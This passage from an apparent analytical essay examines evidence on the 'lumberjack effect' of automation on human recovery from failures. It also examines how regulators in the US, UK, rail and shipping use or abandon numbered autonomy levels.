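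Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If automation slowed recovery by one second in one experiment and by a minute in another, both experiments would get the same score, provided both differences were significant. Every experiment counted equally in the average, whatever its size. The meta-analysis can therefore support the claim that recovery tends to get worse, but a designer can't use it to estimate how much worse.

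The most useful result for designers may be a boundary between the second and third stages. Six experiments compared automation that only helps people understand a situation with automation that also helps them choose an action. Their average tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and her co-authors suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation, and they advise designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery matters.

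The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured recovery on the main task, and the same three researchers wrote up both. The boundary is a good hypothesis, and it makes sense that people find it harder to take over a decision they have stopped making, but these two experiments can't establish it.

The meta-analysis is also evidence against the idea that intermediate levels would keep operators involved enough to recover. The combined results showed no best level, since each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. Degree of automation may still help a designer decide how much risk to accept.

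### Four studies without students

Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning picked out the other four and found a very different picture:

| Participants | Routine main task | Main task after failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military staff routing drones, which was not their own job | −0.82 | not measured | 0 |
| Active-duty military staff in a futuristic drone task | 0 | not measured | 0 |
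| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots in a full simulator | +1 | not measured | not measured |

The average tau for routine work is about 0.05 in these four experiments and about 0.66 in the 12 student experiments that measured routine work. Only one of the four, which studied air traffic controllers, measured recovery on the main task. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that degree of automation may predict performance in simple work that students can learn in a few hours, but they object to using it to predict performance in power stations and aircraft.

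Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, concede that the lack of studies of real operators in complex settings was an "obvious drawback" of their analysis. They say that few such studies existed when they did it.

The zeros in the table are only weak evidence against the effect, though. The meta-analysis counted any non-significant difference as a tie, and very small experiments rarely produce significant results even when the differences are real. Endsley pointed out in 2024 that the first drone study had six participants and the second had three for each level of automation. In both, performance trended worse with more automation when conditions were difficult. The 20 air traffic controllers did better with an automated aid than without one in normal conditions, but there was a weak trend in the opposite direction when the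 aid was unreliable. These three studies are too small or ambiguous to confirm the lumberjack effect among professionals or rule it out.

### The nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reanalysed data from an experiment with licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The Halden project had collected the data in 2002 for another purpose.

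Eight crews of three worked with a computer system that helped them follow the plant's operating procedures. Every crew used all four versions of the system, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation. In each scenario, the crew first spent about half an hour testing the system that relieves excess pressure, by opening and closing 16 small pilot valves and checking that the main relief valves closed properly. One relief valve stuck open. The crew then had to deal with a larger disturbance, such as a leak or a failed pump, followed by an automatic shutdown of the reactor. Both events made the faulty valve a problem again, and the crew had to close a second valve to stop the plant from cooling too fast and losing coolant.

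The lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automation would respond worse to the stuck valve. Jamieson and Skraaning found that the degree of automation had no significant effect on how quickly or how well the crews responded, or on their workload. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction.

Jamieson and Skraaning's slides for a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, report that the overall test for awareness was only just significant (p = 0.05). They also report an effect size of 0.30, which means that automation accounted for 30% of the variation after general differences between people were set aside. That figure comes from a separate test for a steady rise across the four versions. For the overall test, the share works out at about 11%. The rise in awareness is interesting, but less decisive than the 30% figure suggests.

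The operators performed no worse on the objective measures with more automation, but their own opinions did fit the lumberjack effect. They reported more difficulty cooperating with the system (effect size 0.41) and more trouble from being out of the loop (0.20). Both results were clearly significant.

In an earlier experiment from 2002, in a French nuclear simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, as predicted, but the degree of automation had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Judging by the test results, there were only six participants. Jamieson and Skraaning note that most of them were engineers rather than licensed operators, and that they worked alone and didn't have to use the automated system.

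Another of the Halden studies raises doubts about whether researchers can assign levels to realistic work. In 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check this by counting how many controllers, protective systems and automatic programs were active in each scenario and for how long. Different reasonable formulas gave different answers, none matched the experts' classification, and almost any classification was possible. If this is typical of complex plants, researchers can't agree which of two situations is more automated, let alone what a level predicts.

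### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to Jamieson and Skraaning's study of nuclear crews. They argued that the wrong thing had failed, that the measure of awareness was unsuitable, that the study did not measure routine performance, that the researchers had played down the operators' opinions, and that eight crews might be too few.

The most important objection concerns what failed. The lumberjack effect is about people who rely on automation that then fails. In the simulator, a valve failed while the procedure system kept working. A better procedure system might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, just as a better navigation app helps a driver get around a closed road. The experimenters could have tested the prediction directly by making the procedure system recommend a wrong step or stop working.

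Endsley, who otherwise sided with Wickens, thought the valve failure was a fair example of how automation goes wrong in practice. The automated procedure couldn't continue once the valve had stuck, so the crew lost some of its help. The experiment therefore tests something designers need to know, but the meta-analysis tested a somewhat different case, a complete breakdown of the automation.

The researchers measured awareness with a questionnaire after each scenario. It asked operators how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared the answers with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues reply that someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. By the end of the scenario, the operators had also had time to work out what had happened. The more usual method is to stop the simulation, blank the screens and ask about current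 values. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that such interruptions disturb realistic work, and that no measure of awareness has been properly validated for this kind of plant. That may justify their choice, but a rating of importance still doesn't measure what the operators knew at the moment of failure, so the result for awareness should carry little weight on either side.

The lack of a measure of routine performance matters less. Without one, the study can't show a trade-off, but it can still test whether recovery gets worse with more automation, which is the disputed half of the prediction.

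Wickens and colleagues are right that the operators' opinions deserve more attention, since the questions were directly about being out of the loop. Experienced operators may notice that they are losing track of a process before their performance suffers. But they may also dislike an unfamiliar system, as Jamieson and Skraaning suggest. The ratings are a reason to look harder for an effect on performance, but they can't substitute for finding one.

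The small number of crews is a serious limitation, because a moderate decline in recovery could easily have gone unnoticed. When every crew tries two versions of a system, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference across crews. Having the same chance of detecting a difference of half the standard deviation would take about 34 crews.

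Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They accepted that the original analysis may have been somewhat weak, added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the new analysis's statistical power at 94%, which makes a large effect unlikely in those scenarios. But power always refers to an effect of a particular size. The new data also came from the same project and procedure system, so they still leave doubt about what had failed.

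### Accidents and the meaning of failure

In 2024 Endsley added two broader arguments. One was that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic. It doesn't require every crew to do worse with more automation, so a few studies that fail to find it can't refute it. This is true, but if more automation makes poor recovery more likely, a large enough group of professional crews should do worse on average with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning think anyone who offers this prediction to designers has to show that first.

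Endsley also argued from real accidents. Of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost awareness of the situation. These cases are good evidence that the problem affects experienced people outside the laboratory. They can't show that it grows with the degree of automation, because a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which highly automated aircraft landed safely and the accidents that automation prevented. To test that, a researcher would need to know how often pilots who had to recover failed to do so at each degree of automation.

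The dispute over the valve led to a wider argument about what counts as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers had left the term so vague that nobody could tell which failures were suitable for testing predictions. They reviewed three aviation safety events that did not fit the narrow definition, in which the automation simply stops working. They then distinguished three main kinds of failure:

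- Elementary failures happen inside the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power.
- Systemic failures happen when the automation works as its designers intended but receives wrong information or operates in conditions it was not built for. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, software acted on a faulty sensor reading.
- Breakdowns in interaction happen when the design misleads people, for example by hiding which mode the system is in.

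Fifteen commentaries followed. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 experiments on automated driving and could place 93 failure events in these categories, but only two experiments had used a systemic failure. Researchers have mostly tested the effects of automation with one or two kinds of failure, while some of the worst accidents involved another kind. Jamieson and Skraaning noted that none of the commentators defended the usual experimental failures as realistic. The student experiments are therefore a weaker guide to practice, whichever side is right about the nuclear crews.

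Endsley objected that nobody had shown that people respond differently to each kind of failure. If they respond the same way, the stuck valve was a fair test and the nuclear result counts against the lumberjack effect. If they don't, degree of automation can't predict recovery by itself, because the designer would also need to know what was likely to fail. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the Halden project was already studying how operators respond to systemic failures.

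### Evidence from driving

Driving researchers can easily recruit ordinary drivers, the people who will actually use the system. A review of driving studies, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that drivers who took up other tasks had worse situation awareness with either kind of automation than when they drove manually. The review calls the two kinds "markedly different" because a driver with adaptive cruise control still has to watch the road, while a driver in a highly automated car can look away. This fits the idea that the effects of automation depend on what it lets people stop doing, which a category can describe without a ten-step scale.

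The question is still open for cars that the driver has to supervise, as a newer meta-analysis shows. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that partial automation disturbed drivers' workload, while others found much the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. If results vary this much within a single SAE level, the level can't precisely predict how drivers will behave.

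Other researchers still cite the 2014 meta-analysis without these qualifications. Johnson (2025), in a conference paper on industrial work, says that research on levels shows "clear trade-offs" between routine performance and recovery. This fairly summarizes the average results for students on laboratory tasks, but it goes well beyond the evidence on professionals in complex plants.

### An experiment that could settle it

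A decisive experiment would need licensed operators in a realistic simulator, at least two degrees of automation that everyone agrees how to rank, and measures of both routine work and recovery. For some crews the automation would have to fail, and for others equipment would fail while the automation kept working. This would show whether Wickens was right that the stuck valve was the wrong test. Groups of students should also do a simplified version of the job, to show whether expertise or the complexity of the work makes the difference.

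The timing of the failure is the hardest part. If the harm is greatest at the first failure, each crew can provide only one result, because after that it knows what to expect. Researchers would then have to test each degree of automation on different crews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two degrees, they would need about 64 crews for each, or 128 in all. Even a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations would require about 52 crews in all, compared with the eight in the Halden experiment.

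No single laboratory is likely to find that many licensed crews, but several countries could pool theirs. Nuclear operators already train regularly in simulators, so training centres could add the same unannounced failure to one session and record what happened. Researchers would have to agree beforehand on how much slower a response must be to matter for safety. If crews with more automation were slower by at least that much, designers would have good reason to consider degree of automation when deciding how much to automate and how to train people for failures. If the results ruled out a difference of that size, the lumberjack effect would give designers no reason to keep levels for this kind of work.

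## Why regulators use simple categories

Legislators can use the driving levels without knowing whether the levels predict how well people recover from failures. They mainly need to settle who has which duties before anything goes wrong. Categories let them do this with little effort, and anyone who wants to abandon levels has to offer regulators an equally good way to assign duties.

### What a category settles in advance

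Regulators use simple categories partly because the people who rely on them can't wait for engineers to study each car. A carmaker planning a traffic-jam feature wants to know years before launch whether it will need a permit and which crashes it will have to report. If these duties follow from the level of autonomy, the company's lawyers can work them out from the design. A buyer wants to know whether it is legal to read messages in the car, and an insurer has to set a price before the first crash. A police officer who finds someone watching a film at the wheel has to decide at the roadside whether that is legal.

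Categories also let regulators compare similar systems. If an agency combined robotaxi crashes with crashes involving supervised highway systems, it couldn't tell whether computers were driving badly or people were supervising badly. To work out a crash rate for each kind of vehicle, it would need both separate crash counts and the distance each kind had driven.

The driving levels suit regulators because they don't overlap. SAE International gives the example of a system that drives in dense motorway traffic. The system is Level 4 if it can always bring the car to a low-risk state when necessary, and Level 3 if it sometimes relies on the driver to do so. But SAE warns that its document imposes no requirements, and that failing to meet the definition of Level 4 doesn't make a feature "unsafe". A legislature that attaches duties to a level therefore has to justify those duties itself.

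Even with simple categories, a police officer may have trouble telling which one applies. A car can switch from Level 3 to Level 2 during a trip, and the driver may not reliably report which feature was on. The officer can apply the category easily only if the car keeps a record.

### Rules, standards and the number of cases

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix in advance what people must do, from standards, which leave that for an official or a court to decide afterwards. "Drive no faster than 50 km/h" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. A law that attaches duties to SAE's levels is a rule, since the SAE document that defines them is a standard only in the engineering sense.

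*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules typically cost more to create than standards, because officials have to work out the content beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to use, because people have to interpret them before acting and courts have to interpret them again later.

The choice therefore depends on the number of cases. Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* to apply to each case, and a standard costs *S* to write and *s* to apply. For *N* cases, the rule costs *R* + *rN* and the standard costs *S* + *sN*. If the rule costs more to write but less to apply, it is cheaper overall when

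*N* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose an agency can write a rule based on levels for $2 million, or a standard requiring "adequate human supervision" for $500,000. Applying the rule to a new driving system costs $1,000, because someone only has to look up the system's level. Applying the standard costs $16,000 in expert reports and legal advice. The rule costs $1.5 million more to write but saves $15,000 per system, so it is cheaper overall if it applies to more than 100 systems. For 500 systems, the rule would cost $2.5 million in total and the standard $8.5 million.

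Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. A company that can't predict how a court will interpret "adequate" may guess wrong.

But Kaplow also separates when the law gets its content from how detailed it should be. A legislature could fix different duties in advance for every combination of level, road type and top speed, and that would still be a rule. The economic argument supports telling companies their duties beforehand, which is a good reason to have categories of some kind, but it doesn't show that SAE's six levels are the right ones.

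### The cost of the wrong category

The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes. A regulator may put a dangerous system in a category with light duties, or a harmless one in a category with heavy duties. Suppose the rule gives the wrong duties to 10% of systems, and the standard, which requires a closer look at each system, gives the wrong duties to 4%. If a mistake costs $100,000 on average, mistakes add $10,000 per system to the cost of the rule and $4,000 to the cost of the standard. The rule then saves only $9,000 per system and breaks even at 167 systems.

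If a mistake costs $250,000, both approaches cost $26,000 per system. If a mistake costs more than $250,000, the rule is the more expensive approach, however many systems there are. A mistake in a car feature would reach $250,000 at only 50 cents per car, because the same feature may run in half a million cars. The result depends heavily on the two error rates, which are hard to measure when no complete set of tests can verify a level.

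NHTSA, the US road safety agency, found that companies reporting crashes had misclassified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems (SAE's term for Levels 3 to 5) and vice versa. It is working with them to correct the data. NHTSA used to count crashes by whether the vehicle was equipped with an automated driving system, but now counts them by the type of automation in use before the crash.

Specialists find the boundaries difficult too. Kim and colleagues give lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, but SAE excludes it from the levels because it intervenes only briefly and doesn't steer continuously. The system Kim and colleagues describe keeps the car in the middle of its lane, so they may have meant lane centring, which has a similar name but does steer continuously.

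### Two American rules that use the levels

NHTSA's crash-reporting order, first issued in 2021, divides systems at the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* (2025), it covers manufacturers of Level 2 systems, and both manufacturers and operators of automated driving systems. They must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. The 30-second window matters because a system may switch off just before impact. Companies with automated driving systems must also report some less serious crashes.

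California requires permits for vehicles at Level 3 and above. A company needs one permit to test a vehicle with a driver, another to test it without one, and a third to offer it to the public. Only Levels 4 and 5 qualify for driverless testing. To test, a company must also show that it can pay up to $5 million in damages.

| | Levels 0 and 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
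| US crash-reporting order | No reports | Manufacturers report serious crashes | Manufacturers and operators report serious crashes and some lesser ones | Same as Level 3 |
| California permits | None | None | Permits for testing with a driver and for public use | Same as Level 3, plus a permit for driverless testing |

NHTSA has amended its crash-reporting order without changing the order's categories. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, recalls speculation that the new administration would repeal the order. NHTSA instead issued a third amended version, in effect from June 16, 2025, which kept the basic structure but significantly eased some of the reporting duties. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new version dropped some reports and did little about companies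 that report too few crashes.

The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA had announced a proposal to make it permanent. In May 2026, NHTSA sought approval in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* to collect the reports for another three years, again from automated driving systems and Level 2 systems. This is decent evidence for the regulator's case for simple categories, because officials could argue about how much companies should report without also arguing about what kinds of system exist.

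California's experience shows how much a level leaves out. In 2023 the state allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer a Level 3 system to the public, but only on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour. Mercedes needed a permit because of the system's level, but the system was acceptable mainly because of these limits on its operational design domain. In 2025 the state proposed a wide revision of its rules, partly to admit heavy driverless trucks, that kept Level 3 as the threshold for requiring a permit.

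### Grades of automation on the railways

City railways have a numbered scale that causes far less trouble. An international standard for urban rail defines five grades of automation:

| Grade | What the train does | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing automatically | A driver drives by sight, as on many trams |
| 1 | Brakes if the driver goes too fast or passes a stop signal | A driver does the driving |
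| 2 | Drives itself from one station to the next | A driver in the cab starts the train, usually works the doors and deals with problems |
| 3 | Drives itself with nobody in the cab | An attendant on board helps with the doors and emergencies |
| 4 | Does everything in normal service | Nobody has to be on board |

A transport authority can learn a great deal from a train's grade of automation, because the track and its surroundings limit what the train has to handle. Trains can't leave the rails to avoid something, signals keep them apart, and fences or platform doors keep people off the line. Two grade 4 metros therefore have much more in common than two Level 4 road vehicles, and a rule based on the grade is easy to apply and seldom gives the wrong answer. The grade is less informative on main lines, where trains have to cope with level crossings, animals and freight traffic.

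Trains differ from cars in more than their closed track. Transport authorities employ engineers who read the specification before they buy a train, whereas car buyers see advertisements. Train passengers also never have to take over the driving. A scale of autonomy levels probably works best when the surroundings are controlled and only trained staff have duties under it. Railways meet both conditions, so they can't show which matters more.

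Rail regulators can use the grades of automation even though not every line moves through them in order, because regulators need to know who is on the train and what that person has to do. Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since it opened in 1968, and they still have a driver in the cab. Line 1 of the Paris Métro went from grade 2 to grade 4, skipping grade 3.

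### What Level 2 leaves to the driver

In *Unsafe At Any Level* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2020), Canellas and Haga, who study how people work with automation in aviation and military operations, blame the levels themselves for bad design. They mainly criticize Level 2, which leaves the driver "the remainder" of the driving task. Engineers call this leftover allocation, which means automating whatever they can and assuming that a person will do the rest.

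At Level 2 the driver's remaining job is mostly watching, and researchers have known since the 1950s that people can't keep watching for long periods. The driver has little to do until something goes wrong, and then has to take over immediately. The driver also has to judge when to switch the system on or off, which is difficult without knowing what it can handle. Canellas and Haga compare this to a team of two in which only one person has the instructions. If that person can't finish the job, the other has to do it without warning and takes all the blame if it goes badly.

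Canellas and Haga begin with Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in 2018 when a Tesla using Autopilot hit a highway barrier. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if Huang wasn't paying attention despite several warnings. Canellas and Haga reply with a legal test under which a designer can be liable if, at the time of the accident, scientists already knew of a systematic link between that kind of accident and a precaution the designer didn't take. They think nearly 70 years of research on people supervising machines establishes the link.

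This is a strong argument against selling a system that relies on constant attention and does little to maintain it, but a weaker one against the category. The research shows that supervision is hard, but not that carmakers left it to drivers because SAE had a name for the arrangement. If SAE deleted Level 2, the same cars would be on the road and their drivers would have the same job. A regulator could even use the category to fix the problem, such as by requiring every Level 2 car to have a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road. NHTSA had already published design guidance on human factors for Levels 2 and 3. Canellas and Haga don't think this is enough, because it keeps a framework that divides tasks between driver and system, and neglects how the two work together.

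The critics' best argument against regulators is that duties begin at too high a level. A person's job may be hardest at Level 2, but legislators had treated Level 3 as the point where a car needs special attention, since the system then takes over the whole driving task. In 2020, Level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation, and all five fatal Tesla crashes that Canellas and Haga counted were at that level. California's permits still leave this gap at Level 2. The national order does so to a lesser degree, because it requires reports of serious Level 2 crashes.

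### The gap in Level 3

Level 3 has a different problem. The driver may not respond when the system signals them to take over. Kim and colleagues mention that Inagaki and Sheridan tried to repair Level 3's definition using the older ten-level scale, which Sheridan had co-written. Inagaki and Sheridan compared several ways a car could hand over control.

In the simplest design, the automated system prompts the driver to take over within a set time and then switches itself off, whether or not anyone is driving. A second design lets the driver refuse, in which case the system brings the car to a low-risk state, but it still switches off if the driver does nothing. In a third, the system keeps control until the driver has taken over, and if the driver does not, it tries to bring the car to a low-risk state.

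Suppose drivers take over after 90% of requests. Give a successful takeover a value of 10, a safe stop by the car a value of 8, and a moving car with nobody in control a value of −100:

- The simplest design is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.
- If half of the drivers who don't take over use the option to refuse, the second design is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.4.
- The design that keeps control is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8.

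The order doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If drivers respond equally often to each request, a car that keeps control is always better than one that switches off, provided that a stop by the car is better than having nobody in control. Drivers might respond less often if they knew the car would keep control, but even at a 70% response rate the last design would be worth 9.4. The calculation omits the cost of building a car that can stop safely wherever it is, and avoiding that cost may be the main reason to sell a Level 3 system.

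Regulators face a difficulty because the best design had no category. In the 2016 edition of SAE's standard, which Inagaki and Sheridan were criticizing, the driver performed the fallback at Level 3 and didn't need to respond at Level 4. A car that asked the driver to take over but could manage without a response fitted neither level. SAE's first edition, in 2014, had included such a car under "High Automation", so the gap appeared during a revision.

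SAE International's current edition deals with part of the problem by noting that some Level 3 features can reach a low-risk state by themselves in some circumstances, such as when the road has a clear shoulder. It also describes a "failure mitigation strategy", in which the car stops in its lane and turns on its hazard lights if the driver doesn't respond. But this strategy is optional and outside the scope of the levels, so two cars can both be Level 3 even if only one will stop when its driver falls asleep. A regulator who cares about this difference has to require the stop separately, as the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping does.

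### Choosing a lower level to avoid duties

SAE bases levels on design intent, so the company that would bear a level's duties also supplies the main evidence about whether they apply. This may give the company a reason to assign its system a lower level.

In late 2020, while Tesla was testing a city-street driving feature with selected customers, its lawyers told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the feature was Level 2 and would still be Level 2 in its final release. Under that classification, Tesla didn't need an autonomous vehicle permit and didn't have to file the test reports required of permit holders. Earlier that year, Elon Musk had said publicly that Tesla was very close to Level 5. The department accepted Tesla's classification at first, then told a state senator in January 2022 that it was reconsidering.

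Tesla may still have given the right level. Its drivers had to supervise the feature, and if Tesla intended them to keep doing so, Level 2 was correct. If Tesla was really testing a driverless system with customers as safety drivers, SAE's rule on prototypes would make it Level 4. The car would look the same from the outside in either case, so an official would need to know what Tesla's engineers were planning. Musk's statements and the lawyers' letters suggested different plans.

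Advertising gives companies a reason to blur regulators' simple categories. Kim and colleagues found the label "Level 2+" in promotional material from the suppliers ZF and Mobileye. With this label, a company can describe the same product as advanced to buyers and as ordinary driver assistance to regulators.

Defenders of levels reply that people try to get around any legal boundary, and another Californian case supports them. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving test cars in San Francisco without a permit. California's rules didn't yet use the SAE levels. They applied to vehicles that could drive without a person's active control or monitoring, and Uber argued that its cars were exempt because an employee was monitoring them. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved its tests to Arizona, then obtained a California permit the next year. Uber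 had found a way around a rule that didn't use numbered levels, much as a company might find a way around one that did. SAE's rule on prototypes would close this loophole.

The reply is right that abandoning numbers wouldn't end this behaviour, but some boundaries encourage it more than others. Suppose a Level 2 label saves a company $10 million and the fine for a false label is $50 million. A company that cares only about money will be honest if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 20%. The chance may well be lower when the offence is misreporting an intention.

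Regulators could look beyond a company's own statement of its system's level and examine internal plans, the owner's manual, how the car monitors its driver, and the claims in its advertisements. They can also punish misleading advertisements directly. In December 2025, California adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, and the case didn't require changing the system's level.

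Legislators can also reduce what a company gains from having its system classified at the lower level. California's permit rules give a Level 2 system a large advantage, because none of the permit duties apply to it. The crash-reporting order gives it a smaller advantage, because serious crashes must be reported whether the system is Level 2 or higher. If duties increased more gradually, companies would have less reason to dispute a system's level, but the law would be more complicated.

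### Who pays for amendments

Regulators can answer many of these objections by pointing out that SAE can amend its standard, as it did in 2016, 2018 and 2021, but amendments cost money. In the earlier example, the rule cost $2 million to write and saved $15,000 per system. If the agency had to rewrite that rule from scratch every three years, while the broader standard would have needed no changes, each new version would have to cover 134 systems to recover its cost. A small update would cost much less, but in a fast-changing field a rule may go out of date before it covers enough systems.

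When SAE amends its standard, the law doesn't always change with it. If a statute refers to a particular edition, the legislature or an agency has to adopt the new one, and until then engineers and officials may define the same level differently. If the statute refers to whichever edition is current, an unelected committee of engineers can change who needs a permit. Legislators can reasonably prefer to name a particular edition, despite the extra work of updating the law.

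Kim and colleagues eventually want a scheme with several dimensions, and they caution policymakers against endorsing the present one uncritically. Until a better scheme exists, they recommend using the SAE levels mainly for policy, to reduce public misunderstanding. SAE can't enforce this limit because its standard is voluntary, but a legislature could, by keeping Level 2 in its statutes and banning "Level 2+" from advertisements.

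## Rules written without a scale of levels

Most laws that use the SAE levels depend on only one or two of the boundaries between them. California, for example, could have required permits for "systems that drive without supervision" and left out the numbers. Ranking the levels mainly saves words, since "Level 3 and above" covers three categories.

A regulator that needs only a boundary should be able to write workable rules without a ranked scale. Britain and the Pentagon have tried this from the start. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, and several airlines began with a scale and gave it up.

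### Britain draws one line

Between 2018 and 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, reviewed the law on automated vehicles for the British government. They held three consultations and more than 350 meetings, and found that even people working in the field disagreed about what each SAE level covered. Many believed that only a Level 5 system could finish a trip without human help, but a Level 4 system can also do so within its operational design domain. The Commissions kept much of SAE's vocabulary but tied none of their recommendations to a level.

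The Commissions' main argument was that a person either has to watch the road or doesn't, and that once the law lets people look away, it can't fairly punish them for missing something. Engineers can improve driver assistance in small steps, so a very good assistance feature may look much like one that drives by itself. The Commissions therefore wanted a clear line between driver assistance and "self-driving". They chose that term partly because SAE does not use it, which left them free to give it a precise legal meaning.

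To decide which features count as self-driving, the Commissions distinguished monitoring from being receptive to a signal. A person can respond to a fire alarm without having monitored it beforehand. Under the Commissions' test, a feature is self-driving only if it is safe when nobody monitors the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. The person in the driver's seat may still have to answer a "transition demand", a request to take over. The car must make this request through sight, sound and touch, and allow the person enough time to understand what is happening outside.

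Some Level 3 systems would pass the Commissions' test and others would fail. SAE expects a Level 3 user to notice an obvious mechanical failure even if the system gives no warning, but the test does not let a car rely on that. The Commissions also wanted the car to stop itself if nobody responded to the demand, which SAE leaves optional. A law that applied to "Level 3 and above" would therefore have included systems that fail the test.

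The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adopted most of this scheme. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if one of its features is designed to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Officials apply the test to particular places and circumstances, so the same car could pass on motorways and fail in towns.

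The government authorises features one by one. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorisation must specify how people switch the feature on and off, where and when it may drive, and whether it is "user-in-charge" or "no-user-in-charge". A car could have a user-in-charge feature for motorways and a no-user-in-charge feature for parking.

A user-in-charge is someone who sits where they could control the car while such a feature is driving. The UK Parliament gave this person immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They must still be qualified and fit to drive. If the car hands back control in a dangerous situation that it created, the immunity can continue for a short while after they take over, as long as they respond as a careful and competent driver would. In a no-user-in-charge vehicle,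 everyone on board is a passenger, and a licensed operator oversees the journey.

Two yes-or-no questions thus produce three legal positions: driver, user-in-charge and passenger. No provision of the Act depends on their order, although each position requires less of the person than the one before, and a reader could number them from 0 to 2.

The consultations also give some evidence about how many categories people can handle. In 2019 the Commissions proposed separate rules for passenger services and for other vehicles with no responsible person on board. Many respondents found the distinction too complex and hard to apply, so the Commissions replaced it with a single licensing scheme.

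The British category requires officials to be satisfied that the car can do what its maker intends, whereas an SAE level rests on the manufacturer's word alone. But the test still depends on intention, so a company that says it wants drivers to keep watching can stay outside the scheme, much as Tesla stayed outside California's permit system by classifying its feature as Level 2. The Act makes this less attractive because only an authorised feature lets customers legally stop paying attention, and because it is an offence to market an unauthorised one with restricted terms such as "self-driving" or to mislead drivers about whether they have to watch the road.

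The line does little for people using systems on the assistance side. The Commissions acknowledged that people find passive monitoring hard, yet systems that depend on it can still be sold as driver assistance. Canellas and Haga's complaint that duties begin at too high a level therefore applies to Britain too.

Nobody knows yet how well the Act works. Parliament passed it in May 2024, but in 2025 the government was aiming to bring the provisions on the user-in-charge into force in the second half of 2027. Until they take effect, there will be no court cases or crash figures to judge the Act by.

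### Shipping gives up its four degrees

The IMO started with a scale. From 2018 to 2021 it carried out a "regulatory scoping exercise", in which governments went through its treaties to find rules that autonomous ships could not meet. For this purpose it sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy, which West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a marine insurer's guide, describes as follows:

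- Degree 1: seafarers on board operate the ship with the help of automated processes, some of which may run unsupervised at times.
- Degree 2: people elsewhere control the ship remotely, with seafarers on board.
- Degree 3: people elsewhere control the ship remotely, with no seafarers on board.
- Degree 4: the ship makes decisions and acts by itself.

These degrees mix up where the people are with who is in control. Going from Degree 2 to Degree 3 removes the crew but leaves the same remote operator in charge, whereas going from Degree 3 to Degree 4 replaces the operator with software. A ship that navigates by itself while a crew looks after its engines fits none of the degrees well.

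In 2021 the IMO still expected to write a code "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy". That February, the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members inspect and certify ships, had already asked the IMO to re-evaluate the degrees and write requirements for each function in which software replaces a human, or a remote operator replaces someone on board. IACS pointed out in its comments to the IMO's safety committee (2021) that governments in the scoping exercise had each worked from their own assumptions and interpretations.

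The IMO dropped the degrees of autonomy gradually. *Updates on the developments of the IMO MASS Code* (Faivre, 2026) quotes a joint working group that in April 2023 wanted a human master to be responsible for every autonomous ship, "regardless of mode of operation or degree or level of autonomy". Two months later, the IMO's safety committee agreed on "modes of operation" as a working term, according to IACS's *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)* (2026). The final code, which the committee adopted in May 2026, keeps the human master "regardless of the mode of operation" but omits the words "degree or level of autonomy" from the phrase.

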